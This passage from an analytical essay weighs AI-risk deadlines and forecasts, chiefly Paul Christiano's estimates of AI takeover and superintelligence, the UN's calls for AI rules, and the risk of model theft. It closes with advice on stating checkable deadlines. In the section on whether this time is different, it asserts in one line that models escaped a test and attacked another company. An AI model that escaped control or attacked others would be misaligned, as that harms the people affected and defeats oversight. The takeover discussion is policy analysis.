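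OpenAI also has an interest in how the law turns out. Lehane wanted the safety requirements to apply only to the few best-funded laboratories and warned against using them to restrict open models. But the company endorsed four more California bills the same day, including some it had not backed before, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. That makes its warning more credible than if it had issued one every year. The case for a law doesn't depend much on trusting OpenAI, though, because Congress can amend or repeal testing and reporting rules, which makes them worth having even if the window stays open for years.

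Whether Guterres's deadline has been met in November 2027 will depend on which of his requests one checks. Governments could easily "begin discussions" by then, since they hold the next round of the UN's AI dialogue in May. Developing a framework in a year would be very fast for a body that talked about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. *The Express Tribune* calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Other governments have made some progress without those two countries. President Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, up from six governments two weeks earlier.

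Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the request. His record suggests that such appeals continue after a deadline is missed. In 2023 he wanted governments to finish a weapons treaty by 2026, but on 24 November 2026 he was still urging them to launch the negotiations, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. If governments miss the new deadline, they will very likely still be able to act in 2028, but by then they may have lost the chance to act before some danger appears.

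Christiano's claim is harder to dismiss by pointing to the table, because he isn't predicting what politicians will do. Two corrections seem fair. The first is to lengthen his timelines, because alarmed forecasters have lately been somewhat early, with events moving at 65–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If Christiano is early by as much, his three years become 3.3 to 4.6, and "by November 2029" becomes between spring 2030 and summer 2031. His twelve months to a possible superintelligence become 13 to 18, so the companies could wait one to six months before starting a year's security work. The second is to halve his probability, as Richard Ngo suggested doing with Yudkowsky's, which leaves a 5% risk of takeover in the next year.

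Neither correction makes much practical difference. If a takeover would do harm D, removing a 5% risk of it is worth D/20. Even a halt that removed only a tenth of that risk would be worth D/200, and a few months' delay at a few companies does much less harm than that if D is anything like what Christiano describes. The main objection is that a halt could increase the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Christiano's version of a halt partly addresses this, because the companies would use the time to stop that developer from stealing their methods. His version is also reversible, with a condition for ending it. He admits that few people share his view.

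A year without an AI takeover in 2027 will not refute Christiano's 10% forecast. Someone who began by finding his figure and a sceptic's 1% equally credible should still give his figure 48%. If companies go at full speed until November 2029 and there is no takeover, someone who began undecided between his 50% and a sceptic's 3% should still give his figure 34%. His forecast of a one in three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 is a better test and comes sooner. If there is no superintelligence by then and nobody has slowed down, someone who began undecided between that forecast and a sceptic's 2% should give his about 40%.

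### Is it different this time?

The best argument that late 2026 is different starts with who supplies the evidence. In 2000 Yudkowsky made the forecast, interpreted the laboratory results and wrote the plan himself. In 2026 METR measured progress inside a company that was not paying it. The UN's scientific panel, which governments set up and which does not sell AI, warned in July that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Models have also escaped from a test and attacked another company.

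Some of the danger doesn't depend on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If that is right, the companies couldn't keep a determined government out today. The heads of several leading companies also now want to slow down, even though that could cost them a great deal of money.

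Sceptics can reply that people who gave earlier warnings always had something new to point to. Yudkowsky could cite atoms arranged to spell "IBM", Musk had seen DeepMind's work as an investor in the company, and the people who signed the pause letter had GPT-4. Each could have explained why earlier alarms didn't count. In 2035 somebody may cite the mathematical results of 2026 as another example.

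They can also say that the number of warnings reflects how worried people are more than how much danger there is. At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Those leaders had read the same headlines, so they aren't 135 independent observers. Most of the new evidence concerns what AI can do, and METR, which found the faster progress, also agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

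The sceptics are right about politics. Politicians' interest in AI rose in 2023, faded in 2025 and came back stronger in 2026, so a claim that this is the last chance for a law deserves little more credence than the base rate for such claims. Their case is weaker on the technology. Nanoweapons did not exist in 2000 and don't exist now, whereas the systems Christiano worries about are later versions of ones people already use. His dates may well be off by a year or two, but it would take a much larger error to make the security work unnecessary.

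### How to state a deadline that someone can check

Most of the arguments over the older warnings could have been avoided if the warners had written a few more sentences. Someone announcing a deadline should:

- name who must act, what they must do, and the last day on which it would count;
- say which option will be lost, separating the chance to prevent something from the chance to regulate it afterwards;
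- keep the date of the request apart from the date of the danger;
- give a probability, and say whether it assumes that people ignore the warning;
- describe what an outsider would see if the option had closed, and what they would see if it hadn't;
- say in advance what would change their mind.

People who judge deadlines should still settle on the option first, count the forgotten warnings along with the famous ones, and score stated probabilities over many forecasts. A single forecast of 30% can't be right or wrong, but if someone gives ten of them, about three should come true.

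Christiano's worry about theft could be put like this. The names are real, but the dates and figures are invented:

"By 30 November 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic should each have passed a break-in test run by an outside team. If they haven't, I think there is a 40% chance somebody will steal the methods behind one of their best models by the end of 2028. After a theft, neither company could make the world safer by slowing down alone, though governments could still agree on a joint halt. If both companies fail the test and investigators have found no theft by the end of 2030, I was probably too pessimistic."
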